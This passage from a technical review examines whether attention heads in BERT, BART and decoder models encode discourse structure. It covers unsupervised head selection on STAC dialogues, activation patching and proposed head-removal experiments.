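Every individual head scores above the chain, but every layer scores below it when its heads are averaged. Learning to reorder STAC dialogues raised the best head's score by 1.9 points but the best layer's by only 0.2. The improvement apparently did not extend to most heads in the layer, which supports the view that useful structure is concentrated in a few heads.

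Averaging a layer's heads did better than using a single head in one case. When Li and colleagues had only ten annotated dialogues for choosing the layer or head, BART's averaged layer scored 59.4 and its single head 54.6 on the 48 test dialogues whose annotations form trees without crossing links. With 50 annotated dialogues, the single head scored 64.8 and the averaged layer 62.1. The most likely reason is that ten dialogues are enough to choose well among 12 layers but not among 192 heads, so the averaged layer's lead with ten dialogues is poor evidence that the heads complement one another.

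Averaging a whole layer is a crude test because it mixes the good heads with many that have little to do with discourse. A better method would build a separate tree from each leading head, count how many of these trees contain each span, and use CKY to find the tree with the highest total count. This can correct a mistake only if most of the heads don't share it. The dependency trees from BERT and BART share so many mistakes that combining them may help little, but their constituency trees differ more.

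Combining heads improved Mareček and Rosa's phrase trees, but they chose the heads using reference parses. For discourse, researchers would need to choose the heads on documents separate from those used for scoring. They would also need to compare the result with a combination of the same number of untrained heads, because pooling many noisy trees could improve the score alone. If the combined tree still beat the best single head by a clear margin, the model's discourse structure could not be located in a single head.

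## Can a good head be found without annotated trees?

Researchers found all the discourse heads described so far by comparing each head's trees with human ones, so part of the evidence for these heads comes from selecting the best matches. For instance, BERT scored higher than the chain on news articles, but it lost this lead when Huber and Carenini chose the head using separate documents. If some property of the attention itself identified the right head, researchers would need annotated trees only to test that head.

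*Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) gives another reason to search without annotations, though its argument is about sentence grammar. A model may have learned a valid structure that doesn't match the annotators' guidelines, and a search guided by their trees would miss it. Its method ranks heads by a score that needs no human trees, then combines the highest-ranked ones. Li and colleagues tried searching for discourse structure in dialogue without labels.

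### Dialogues as graphs

Their test data, the STAC corpus, contains 1,161 chats between people playing an online version of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*. The chats are short, with about 11 EDUs and three speakers each, and players spend much of their time bargaining over resources. The annotations follow Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which defines its relations in terms of formal semantics. Common relations in STAC include Question-answer pair, Comment and Acknowledgement. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026) count SDRT's ability to handle conversations among several people as an advantage over RST.

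An SDRT analysis can be a graph, so a tree can't always match it. Suppose one player asks whether anyone has wood to trade, two others each answer no, and the first player replies "OK" to both. Each "no" attaches to the question and "OK" attaches to each "no", which makes four links. A tree over four EDUs has only three links, so even the best tree misses one. The chain, which attaches each EDU to the one before it, wrongly attaches the second "no" to the first. Two of its three links are correct, and they cover two of the four true links. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 57%.

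Li and colleagues extract only trees without crossing links, so their method could get a perfect score on just 48 of the 109 test dialogues. They also ignore relation labels and replace SDRT's complex units, which group several EDUs, with single EDUs.

### Choosing a head by the strength of its links

Li and colleagues build a tree from each head in BART's encoder, as in the work on monologue, but they don't let an EDU attach to a later one, because a speaker can't respond to something no one has said yet. They enforce this by setting the score of every such link to zero.

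This rule is sensible, but it builds some knowledge of dialogue into every head's tree. The first EDU is always the root and the second always attaches to it, which fixes about a tenth of all links before attention is used. The rule also makes the inverse chain impossible, so a head can't score badly merely because its links run the wrong way.

To choose among the 192 heads, Li and colleagues use a measure that they call Dependency Attention Support (DAS). It is the average score of the links in the tree that a head yields. For a tree *T* over *n* EDUs, where *w*(*i* → *j*) is the score for attaching EDU *j* to EDU *i*,

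$$\text{DAS}(T) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{(i \rightarrow j) \in T} w(i \rightarrow j)$$

The global version picks the head with the highest average DAS over all dialogues. The local version picks the head with the highest DAS for each dialogue separately. If *T*<sub>h</sub><sup>g</sup> is the tree that head *h* yields for dialogue *g*, the two choices are

$$h_{\text{global}} = \arg\max_h \sum_g \text{DAS}(T_h^g), \qquad h_{\text{local}}^g = \arg\max_h \text{DAS}(T_h^g)$$

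DAS measures how strongly a head supports its own tree, not whether that tree is correct. In the museum text, the example head's best dependency tree had three links with a total score of 1.00, so its DAS is 0.33. A second head might score 0.40 for every link between neighbours and almost nothing elsewhere. Its best tree would be the chain, which gets one attachment wrong, but its DAS would be 0.40, so it would rank above the example head.

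### Training on shuffled dialogues

Li and colleagues also tried to strengthen the discourse information in BART before searching for it. Fine-tuning BART for summarization or question answering hardly helped, so they instead fine-tuned it to put shuffled dialogues back in order, a task that needs no discourse annotations. A model can do this task better if it learns, for instance, which question an answer belongs to.

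Shuffling all the utterances at random gave very limited improvements, so they mixed four gentler methods. One shuffles three utterances and leaves the rest in place, another swaps neighbouring turns by different speakers, a third rearranges larger blocks, and the fourth groups everything each speaker wrote. They trained one model on STAC's own chats and another on DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday conversations.

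For comparison, they also chose heads using 10, 30 or 50 annotated dialogues from outside the test set, and averaged the results over ten random samples. These are the F1 scores on the test dialogues:

| How the head is chosen | BART | BART, reordering DailyDialog | BART, reordering STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, global | 56.6 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| DAS, local | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| 10 annotated dialogues | 57.0 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
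| 30 annotated dialogues | 57.3 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| 50 annotated dialogues | 57.4 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Oracle head | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.5 |

The chain scores 56.8, and the better of two supervised parsers scores 73.8.

The search without annotations essentially failed to beat the chain. Its best F1, 57.2, is 0.4 points higher, a lead of about four correct links in 109 dialogues. The test set has 1,128 links, and trees for all the dialogues would have about 1,040, so one point of F1 corresponds to roughly 11 correct links.

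That result also comes from the local version, which can use a different head for every dialogue, so it is poor evidence that one particular head holds the structure. The global version must select a single head, and none of its three selections does better than the chain.

A small number of annotations helps much more, at least after training on STAC. Fifty dialogues are enough to find a head within 0.2 points of the oracle, and that head beats the chain by about 27 links. It keeps its advantage on new dialogues, so the advantage isn't just luck in the search. But Li and colleagues trained the model, chose the head and tested it on chats about the same game. With plain BART, even the oracle head beats the chain by only 0.8 points.

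All these scores use EDUs marked by annotators. When Li and colleagues divided the text into EDUs automatically, the chain fell to 48.9, while the STAC model scored 50.8 with global DAS, 51.1 with local DAS and 52.2 with 50 annotated dialogues. This is the best result for the label-free measure. It isn't clear why segmentation errors hurt the chain more than the heads.

### Which head the measure picks

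The oracle head is in the same position in all three models, in one of the deeper layers. As in monologue, this may only be because the models share pretrained weights.

DAS picks a different head in every case. Li and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation because its choice is always among the best 10% of heads. But the head it picks in plain BART scores below the chain, a rule that ignores the words. If that head is in the top 10%, about 90% of BART's heads also score below the chain. The three successes aren't independent either, because the models share most of what they learned.

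Li and colleagues tested DAS on 11 models in total, including RoBERTa and models pretrained on conversations. In five of them, the head DAS chooses globally scores 56.8, the same as the chain. The strongest links in these heads probably join neighbouring EDUs, so DAS returns the chain or something close to it. DAS does much worse on DialoGPT, a decoder trained on conversations, where its global choice scores 42.7 and the oracle head scores 56.2.

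A better measure might correct for distance by subtracting the head's average score for EDUs the same distance apart from each link's score. This requires no annotations, and a purely positional head would score close to zero however strong its links were.

### Distant links and long dialogues

Unlike the chain, BART can find links between EDUs that aren't neighbours, a difference that isn't visible in overall F1. BART trained to reorder STAC finds 20% of these links, and 44% of the non-neighbouring links it proposes are correct. Plain BART also finds 20%, and 41% of its proposals are correct, so most of this ability comes from pretraining.

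By these figures, the reordering model finds about 100 distant links that the chain misses. Yet even its oracle head gets only about 29 more links right than the chain in total, so the model must miss at least 70 of the neighbouring links that the chain gets right. The head's trees may still be better for some uses, such as finding which question a late answer belongs to, even if their F1 is no higher.

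The 44% on STAC comes from an easier task than the roughly 13% that the summarizer's leading head scores on distant links in GUM. A STAC dialogue has only about a tenth as many EDUs as a GUM document, and backward links are also banned, so each EDU has only a handful of possible parents.

Accuracy drops sharply once a link skips even one EDU, and nearly all the models fail on links longer than six EDUs, though the STAC model found one that spans 13. Links of six or more make up less than 5% of the total, so they have little effect on F1.

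The models beat the chain in dialogues with fewer than 23 EDUs but did worse in those with 23 to 30, where they predicted too many false distant links. Only four test dialogues fall in that longer range, so this is weak evidence about length, but it is consistent with the summarizer's difficulty with the large-scale structure of documents.

The results are better on the 48 dialogues whose annotations are trees without crossing links. With the STAC model, the chain scores 62.0 on these, the local version of DAS 63.3 and the head chosen with 50 annotated dialogues 68.1. The overall score is therefore modest partly because a tree cannot fully match a graph. The 48 dialogues are also shorter, averaging about seven EDUs, and the chosen head's six-point lead over the chain amounts to 16 links. The extracted trees are still taller and thinner than the human ones, averaging 5.3 in height against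 4.0.

### Later work with few or no annotations

Li, Braud and colleagues (2024) kept the attention-head method in *Discourse Relation Prediction and Discourse Parsing in Dialogues with Minimal Supervision*. They took the links from the head chosen with 50 STAC dialogues and trained a BERT classifier to label them. A supervised parser trained on the same 50 dialogues scored 55.1 on links, four points below the head. The chain baseline, which links each utterance to the one before it and needs no annotations, also beat that parser. When trained on 947 dialogues, the parser reached 70.7.

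They then applied the same head to technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The existing annotated corpus, Molweni, was full of near-duplicate dialogues and inconsistent annotations, so they had 50 dialogues annotated again. The head scored 75.6 on these, well above the 61.5 of the parser trained on all of STAC but slightly below the chain, which scores 76.9 according to Cimino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence-based Dialogue Discourse Structure Extraction using Open-Source Large Language Models*. The chain does well because about three-quarters of the links in these chats join neighbours, so the head's score is not strong evidence that it works on new kinds of dialogue.

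Cimino and colleagues abandoned attention heads and used a language model, Vicuna-13B, to estimate how predictable each possible thread of conversation was. They then built a graph from the most predictable threads. Without annotations, their method scored 58.1 on STAC, 1.3 points above the chain. But the method penalizes distance between turns, and without that penalty it scored only 47.7. The built-in preference for nearby turns therefore accounts for about ten points, far more than the lead over the chain.

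Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Mutual Learning of Discourse Parsing and Topic Segmentation in Dialogue*, used BART's attention only as a starting point. They combined it with scores for changes of topic and trained the two to agree, on the principle that related turns usually share a topic. Their method scored 55.2 on STAC, compared with 42.9 when they reran the attention-head method. The rerun score is 14 points below the one Li and colleagues reported, so the set-ups must differ considerably. Xu, Jiang and colleagues don't report a chain baseline, so it is hard to tell how good 55.2 is.

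Prompting a large language model for the links now works better than reading them from an attention head. Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, gave models one turn at a time, along with the links predicted so far. Without annotated examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.3 on STAC and GPT-5-mini 66.0, about seven points above the best head chosen with 50 dialogues. Some of these models may have seen the public STAC data in training. The Llama 3 model in *Llamipa* (2024), fine-tuned on annotated dialogues, reached 77.5.

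Prompting can also work well with very few annotations. Tomisaki and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on Japanese translations of dialogues from the game *Minecraft*. Its F1, which counted relation labels as well as links, rose from 0.41 with no annotated dialogues to 0.60 with one and 0.72 with four, compared with 0.79 for fine-tuned Llama 3 parsers. These systems parse better than any single BART head, but their scores come from the whole model's output and don't show where discourse structure is located inside it.

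## Does the model use the heads that yield the trees?

A high-scoring tree shows where a head attends, but the model might do just as well without that head. Xiao and colleagues (2021), Huber and Carenini (2022) and Li and colleagues (2023) all compared extracted trees with human annotations, but none removed or altered the heads behind the best trees to see what the model lost. The later two studies did examine fine-tuned models, but fine-tuning changes every head at once, so it can't isolate the contribution of one. The available evidence on whether heads are used comes from other models and other tasks.

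### Attention as explanation

Researchers were debating a similar inference before anyone extracted discourse trees from BERT. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the words that get the most attention are the ones responsible for a prediction. Most of its models used a pre-transformer design, in which a recurrent network read the text in both directions and a single attention layer then weighted the network's hidden states to produce the answer.

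Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with each word's gradient, which measures how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in that word. In their recurrent network, the average rank correlation was 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. In a simpler model that processed every word separately, it was 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the correlation is lower in the recurrent network because each of its hidden states mixes information from the whole text. BERT's vectors mix information in a similar way.

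Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models. On one negative film review, the model had attended heavily to "waste". A very different set of weights, which favoured "was", gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by 0.006. They concluded that attention weights should not be treated as explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others, so inserting arbitrary weights breaks that connection. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer, since the model reduces each film review, which averages 179 tokens in the data, to a single number.

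In their own, more informative tests, they trained models whose attention was always uniform. On news topics, these models scored an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. They excluded datasets with such small differences from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also passed the learned weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The learned weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

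Both sides can be right about discourse heads, since an attention pattern can be informative without being necessary. The extraction studies address only whether it is informative. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends replacing attention with saliency methods, which estimate how much each input word affects the output. That is sensible for finding important words, but a discourse tree describes links between clauses, which a list of important words doesn't include. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

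### Large weights on small vectors

To take account of the vectors a head copies as well as its weights, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where *α*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight and *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is the vector for token *j* after the head has transformed it. They measure the contribution of token *j* by the length of the product, ‖*α*<sub>ij</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)‖. A large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing.

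In BERT-base, the tokens that get large attention weights but generally contribute little are mostly punctuation and the markers at the start and end of the input. For the marker that closes each passage, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled out. The correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06. BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors, but not less attention.

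Using contributions instead of weights could change a discourse tree. Suppose that in the museum text, "refunds" gives 0.6 of its attention to the full stop after "failed" and 0.2 to "closed", and that the transformed vectors have lengths of 1 and 8. Averaged over the six tokens in EDU 2 and the four in EDU 1, the weights are 0.10 and 0.05, so for this word they support attaching the refunds to the broken heating. The average contributions are 0.10 and 0.40, which support attaching the refunds to the closing instead. Kobayashi and colleagues found that contributions matched words with their translations more accurately than weights did, so discourse trees built from contributions would be worth trying. They would still show only what a head adds to the vectors, which later layers might not use.

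A head can even yield a good tree while barely changing the hidden state. Its attention weights must sum to 1, but *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that a head can leave the hidden state nearly unchanged by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. In decoders, this is often the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set that token's value vector to zero in every head, and performance barely fell.

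Tree extraction can't detect such a head. If a head gives 98% of its attention to a marker outside every EDU, the procedure discards that 98% and builds a tree from the rest. Multiplying all the remaining scores by 50 would give the same tree, because CKY and Eisner depend only on the scores' relative sizes.

### A summarizer with fixed discourse attention

The closest work to an intervention in an encoder came before the extraction studies. In *Do We Really Need That Many Parameters In Transformer For Extractive Summarization?*, Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2020) used the same kind of summarizer as the 2021 study, with either EDUs or whole sentences as units. They replaced the learned attention between these units with a fixed matrix derived from a discourse tree. The trees came from the 2017 parser that Huber and Carenini later used as their supervised baseline.

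They turned trees into attention in several ways. With a dependency tree, each EDU attends only to its parent. With a constituency tree, two EDUs attend to each other more if they share more of the spans that contain them. In the museum text, EDU 1 would give EDU 2 twice as much attention as EDU 3, because EDUs 1 and 2 share a small span as well as the whole text. A third version also gives extra weight to nuclei. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on CNN and Daily Mail articles:

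| Attention between units | Summaries made of EDUs | Summaries made of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, eight heads | 41.02 | 41.82 |
| Learned, one head | 40.92 | 41.71 |
| Constituency tree | 40.80 | 41.64 |
| Constituency tree with nuclearity | 40.76 | 41.64 |
| Dependency tree | 40.43 | 41.44 |
| Fixed random numbers | 40.36 | 41.27 |
| None | 39.89 | 40.97 |

The constituency trees do nearly as well as a learned head, but the model without attention between units scores only about one point lower. On EDUs, one learned head adds 1.03 points to that model, a constituency tree adds 0.91 and fixed random numbers add 0.47. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here because the task barely needs attention, which makes it a poor test of what attention does. The dependency tree hardly beats random numbers, perhaps because letting each EDU attend to only one other unit discards too much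 information.

The results also depend on the set-up. In a second version with a larger attention component, the plain constituency tree scored 40.28 on EDUs, compared with 40.21 with no attention. Adding nuclearity raised the tree's score to 40.70, slightly above the 40.64 of a single learned head.

These experiments show that discourse-tree attention can be enough for a summarizer, but not that ordinary summarizers learn it. Xiao and colleagues trained each model with its fixed matrix in place, so the other weights could adapt to whatever the matrix supplied. An ordinary summarizer might reach the same score in a different way. Random attention gave almost half the benefit of a learned head, but that doesn't imply that ordinary models learn random attention.

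The constituency trees direct most attention to neighbouring units, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from discourse. A fixed matrix that favours nearby units would have been a useful control. Xiao and colleagues cite work on translation in which fixed positional heads and one learned head were enough to preserve performance.

### Swapping activations between two texts

Activation patching tests a model that has already been trained. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one crucial respect and saves its internal values, or activations. They then run the model on one of the texts again, replace a single activation with its counterpart from the other run, and check whether the output moves towards the output for the other text.

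In "The museum had spare heaters, yet it was ___ to stay open", the model should prefer "unable". Suppose its score for "able" minus its score for "unable" is −3, and that this difference is +5 when "so" replaces "yet". If copying one layer's activation from the "so" run into the "yet" run raises the difference from −3 to +1, the patch has covered 4 of the 8 points between the two runs, so its effect is 0.5. An effect near 0 means that replacing the activation made little difference, although another component may have compensated.

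Miao and Kan used this idea to look for the parts of GPT-2 medium that process discourse relations. They gave the model the start of a sentence and two possible endings. For example, the endings for "The museum closed early because ___" were "the heating had failed" and "visitors were given refunds". Changing "because" to "so" should reverse the choice. Their dataset has 27,754 such items, and a language model wrote the alternative endings.

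They patched connections, each of which carries the output of one component to a later one. The components are attention heads and MLP layers, the steps that transform each token's vector separately. Patching every connection in turn would be slow, so they estimated the effect of each one as

$$g(e) \approx (z^{\text{orig}} - z^{\text{cf}})^{\top} \nabla L$$

*z* is the activation that the connection carries in the original and counterfactual runs, and the gradient measures how sharply the model's preference *L* responds to changes in *z*. This was about a thousand times faster. For each relation, they ranked the connections by the size of the estimated effect and kept the top 1,000 as a circuit.

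Patching about 200 of these connections restored around 90% of the full model's preference for the original ending, while random sets of 200 restored almost none of it. A circuit from another task levelled off at around 50%, so some of the recovery doesn't require anything specific to discourse. That task was to predict "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to". For the Conjunction and Equivalence relations, its circuit did at least as well as the discourse circuit.

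The circuits came from the Penn Discourse Treebank, which labels relations between pairs of text spans without joining them into a document tree. After Miao and Kan matched the labels, the circuits also worked on relations from GUM's RST annotations and from SDRT dialogues. With about 200 connections, they did nearly as well as circuits found directly on those corpora. SDRT was the hardest case, with only 50% recovery after 100 connections. The RST items still had the same form, with a first span, an inserted connective and two endings, so the result shows transfer between sets of relation labels.

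Fine-tuning may also have helped create the circuits. After Miao and Kan trained GPT-2 only to follow the format, it chose correctly 46% of the time with the original connectives and 58% with the altered ones. They searched for circuits only after training it further on held-out examples of the relations, which raised both figures to 80%.

### Cause and antithesis in LLaMA and Mistral

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein studied models that could already do the task. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA-3-8B chose between "able" and "unable" with an F1 of 0.96, and Mistral-7B with 0.80. To stop the models from relying on "so" and "yet" alone, Bhattacharyya and Wein included sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", where the bad behaviour reverses the usual answer.

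Bhattacharyya and Wein found that patching the output of attention layers changed the answers, whereas patching MLP layers hardly did. The effect came from early and middle attention layers at the word "so" or "yet", and from later middle layers at the last token. When they replaced everything a layer passes on at the last token, the answer flipped from around layer 15 of 32 onward. They conclude that the models largely settle on an answer by then and that later layers pass it on.

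Attention was likely to matter here because, in a decoder, information about whether the sentence contained "so" or "yet" can reach the last token only through attention. The small effect of the MLP layers is more informative, although a single layer can look unimportant if its neighbours do similar work.

Their probes of individual heads point to similar layers. At "so" or "yet", the probes found the answer mainly in layers 8 to 16 and in two heads of layer 3. Other probes identified whether the first clause described something good or bad, which together with the connective determines the answer. These worked best around layer 10, give or take five layers. At the last token, probes of several heads in layers 13 and 14 were almost perfectly accurate. However, the patching replaced the output of a whole attention layer, so it doesn't show whether the two heads in layer 3 affect the answer.

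The important connections also varied with the prompt. Of the top 1,000, 51% were the same with and without examples. For verbs with a negative sense, the overlap was only 33.9%. So a head that matters under one prompt could matter much less under another for the same relation.

### What carries over to encoders

The method is easy to apply here too. Researchers could hide the connective in "The museum closed early ___ the heating had failed" and patch BERT's heads to see which ones change its prediction from "although" to "because". With BART, they could measure how a patch changes the probability of a given summary.

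The layer numbers and circuits don't carry over from decoders to encoders. In an encoder, the vector for "closed" can draw on the explanation that follows it, which is impossible in a decoder. The decoder studies also gave the models related clauses and an explicit connective, while a discourse tree has to show which clauses are related, often with no connective in the text.

The patches also don't isolate the attention weights, which the extraction studies use to build trees. Changing "yet" to "so" could alter the vectors a head copies without changing its weights, in which case both sentences would yield the same tree. To test those weights, researchers would have to patch them alone.

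They would also need pairs of texts in which the last sentence links to different clauses. After "The museum closed early because the heating had failed", the sentence "Visitors were given refunds" follows from the closing, while "Engineers were sent downstairs" follows from the broken heating. If a head tracks this difference, its attention should move from "closed" to "failed". Patching those attention weights should then change what the model infers about why the engineers were sent.

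### Does locating knowledge help to edit it?

Research on facts suggests caution in expecting that editing a few heads would improve or damage a model's grasp of discourse, even if those heads stored discourse structure. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, using a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restores the activations around one layer and checks whether the right answer returns. The study also edited the facts at different layers.

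The layers where patching best restored a fact were no better places to edit it. The correlation between restoration and editing success was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%. The patching results added most when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same kind of noisy input as in the patching, but even then they explained only about 3% more of the variation.

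Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding where a change will alter its output. An edit in one layer may override what other layers have accumulated. They don't conclude that the patching results were wrong.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extended the criticism to attention heads. An earlier study had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. With that simple method, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, 16 random heads often worked just as well as the chosen ones. They also tried editing single heads, and for five of 24 picked at random, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning across the whole model. None of the five had done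 well on the probe.

A successful edit to a discourse head would therefore be weak evidence that the head normally handles discourse. Removing the head is a better test because it takes away what the head contributes instead of adding something new. Removal experiments still need controls that get exactly the same treatment, as Wang and Veitch's results with random heads show.

### A removal test

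A decisive experiment would remove the heads that yield the best trees from one copy of the model and matched control heads from another, then compare how much each copy's performance drops on discourse tasks and on other tasks. Researchers would choose the tree heads using separate annotated documents, based on how much more accurate their trees are than those from the distance-only version of the same head.

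The control heads should come from the same layers as the tree heads and have a similar preference for nearby tokens. They should also contribute about as much to the hidden states, since removing idle heads would do no damage and make the tree heads seem important by comparison. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines inactive heads as those that can be zeroed out, and finds them using several measures rather than only attention to the first token. With 100 matched control sets, researchers could check whether removing the tree heads does more damage than removing nearly any of the control sets.

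Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any in training. Replacing it with the head's average output on other documents would be less disruptive. Researchers shouldn't retrain the model afterwards, because pruning studies show that the remaining heads can learn the removed heads' functions.

The discourse tasks should include links between distant clauses without connectives. The others could be grammar within a sentence and the prediction of masked words. If *L* is the loss in performance on a common scale, the quantity of interest is

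$$D = \left(L^{\text{tree}}_{\text{discourse}} - L^{\text{control}}_{\text{discourse}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{tree}}_{\text{other}} - L^{\text{control}}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Suppose that removing the tree heads lowers the discourse score by 9 points and the grammar score by 3, while removing the controls lowers them by 4 and 3. Then *D* is 5, and the extra damage is specific to discourse. If removing the controls also lowers the scores by 9 and 3, *D* is 0 and the tree heads are no more important than their controls.

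A second version would keep the heads but replace their attention weights with the distance-only average, leaving the vectors they copy unchanged. If the sceptics are right that the patterns contribute only a preference for nearby text, this should do little harm. If the model uses the discourse structure in those patterns, it should get worse at distant links in particular.

A *D* near zero would be harder to interpret, because discourse information might be widely spread, or the model might have several small sets of heads that are each sufficient, as gating experiments suggest for grammar. Removing progressively larger sets of heads would help distinguish these cases. If there are a few backup sets, discourse performance should drop abruptly once the last one is removed, whereas it should decline gradually if the information is widely spread.

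The 48-head summarizer from 2021 would be an easy place to start, because one head clearly leads and the other 47 can serve as comparisons. ROUGE would be too coarse a measure, since a similar summarizer trained without any attention between units lost only about a point. A better test would be whether removing the leading head makes the summarizer worse at ranking nuclei above their satellites, especially when several clauses separate the two.
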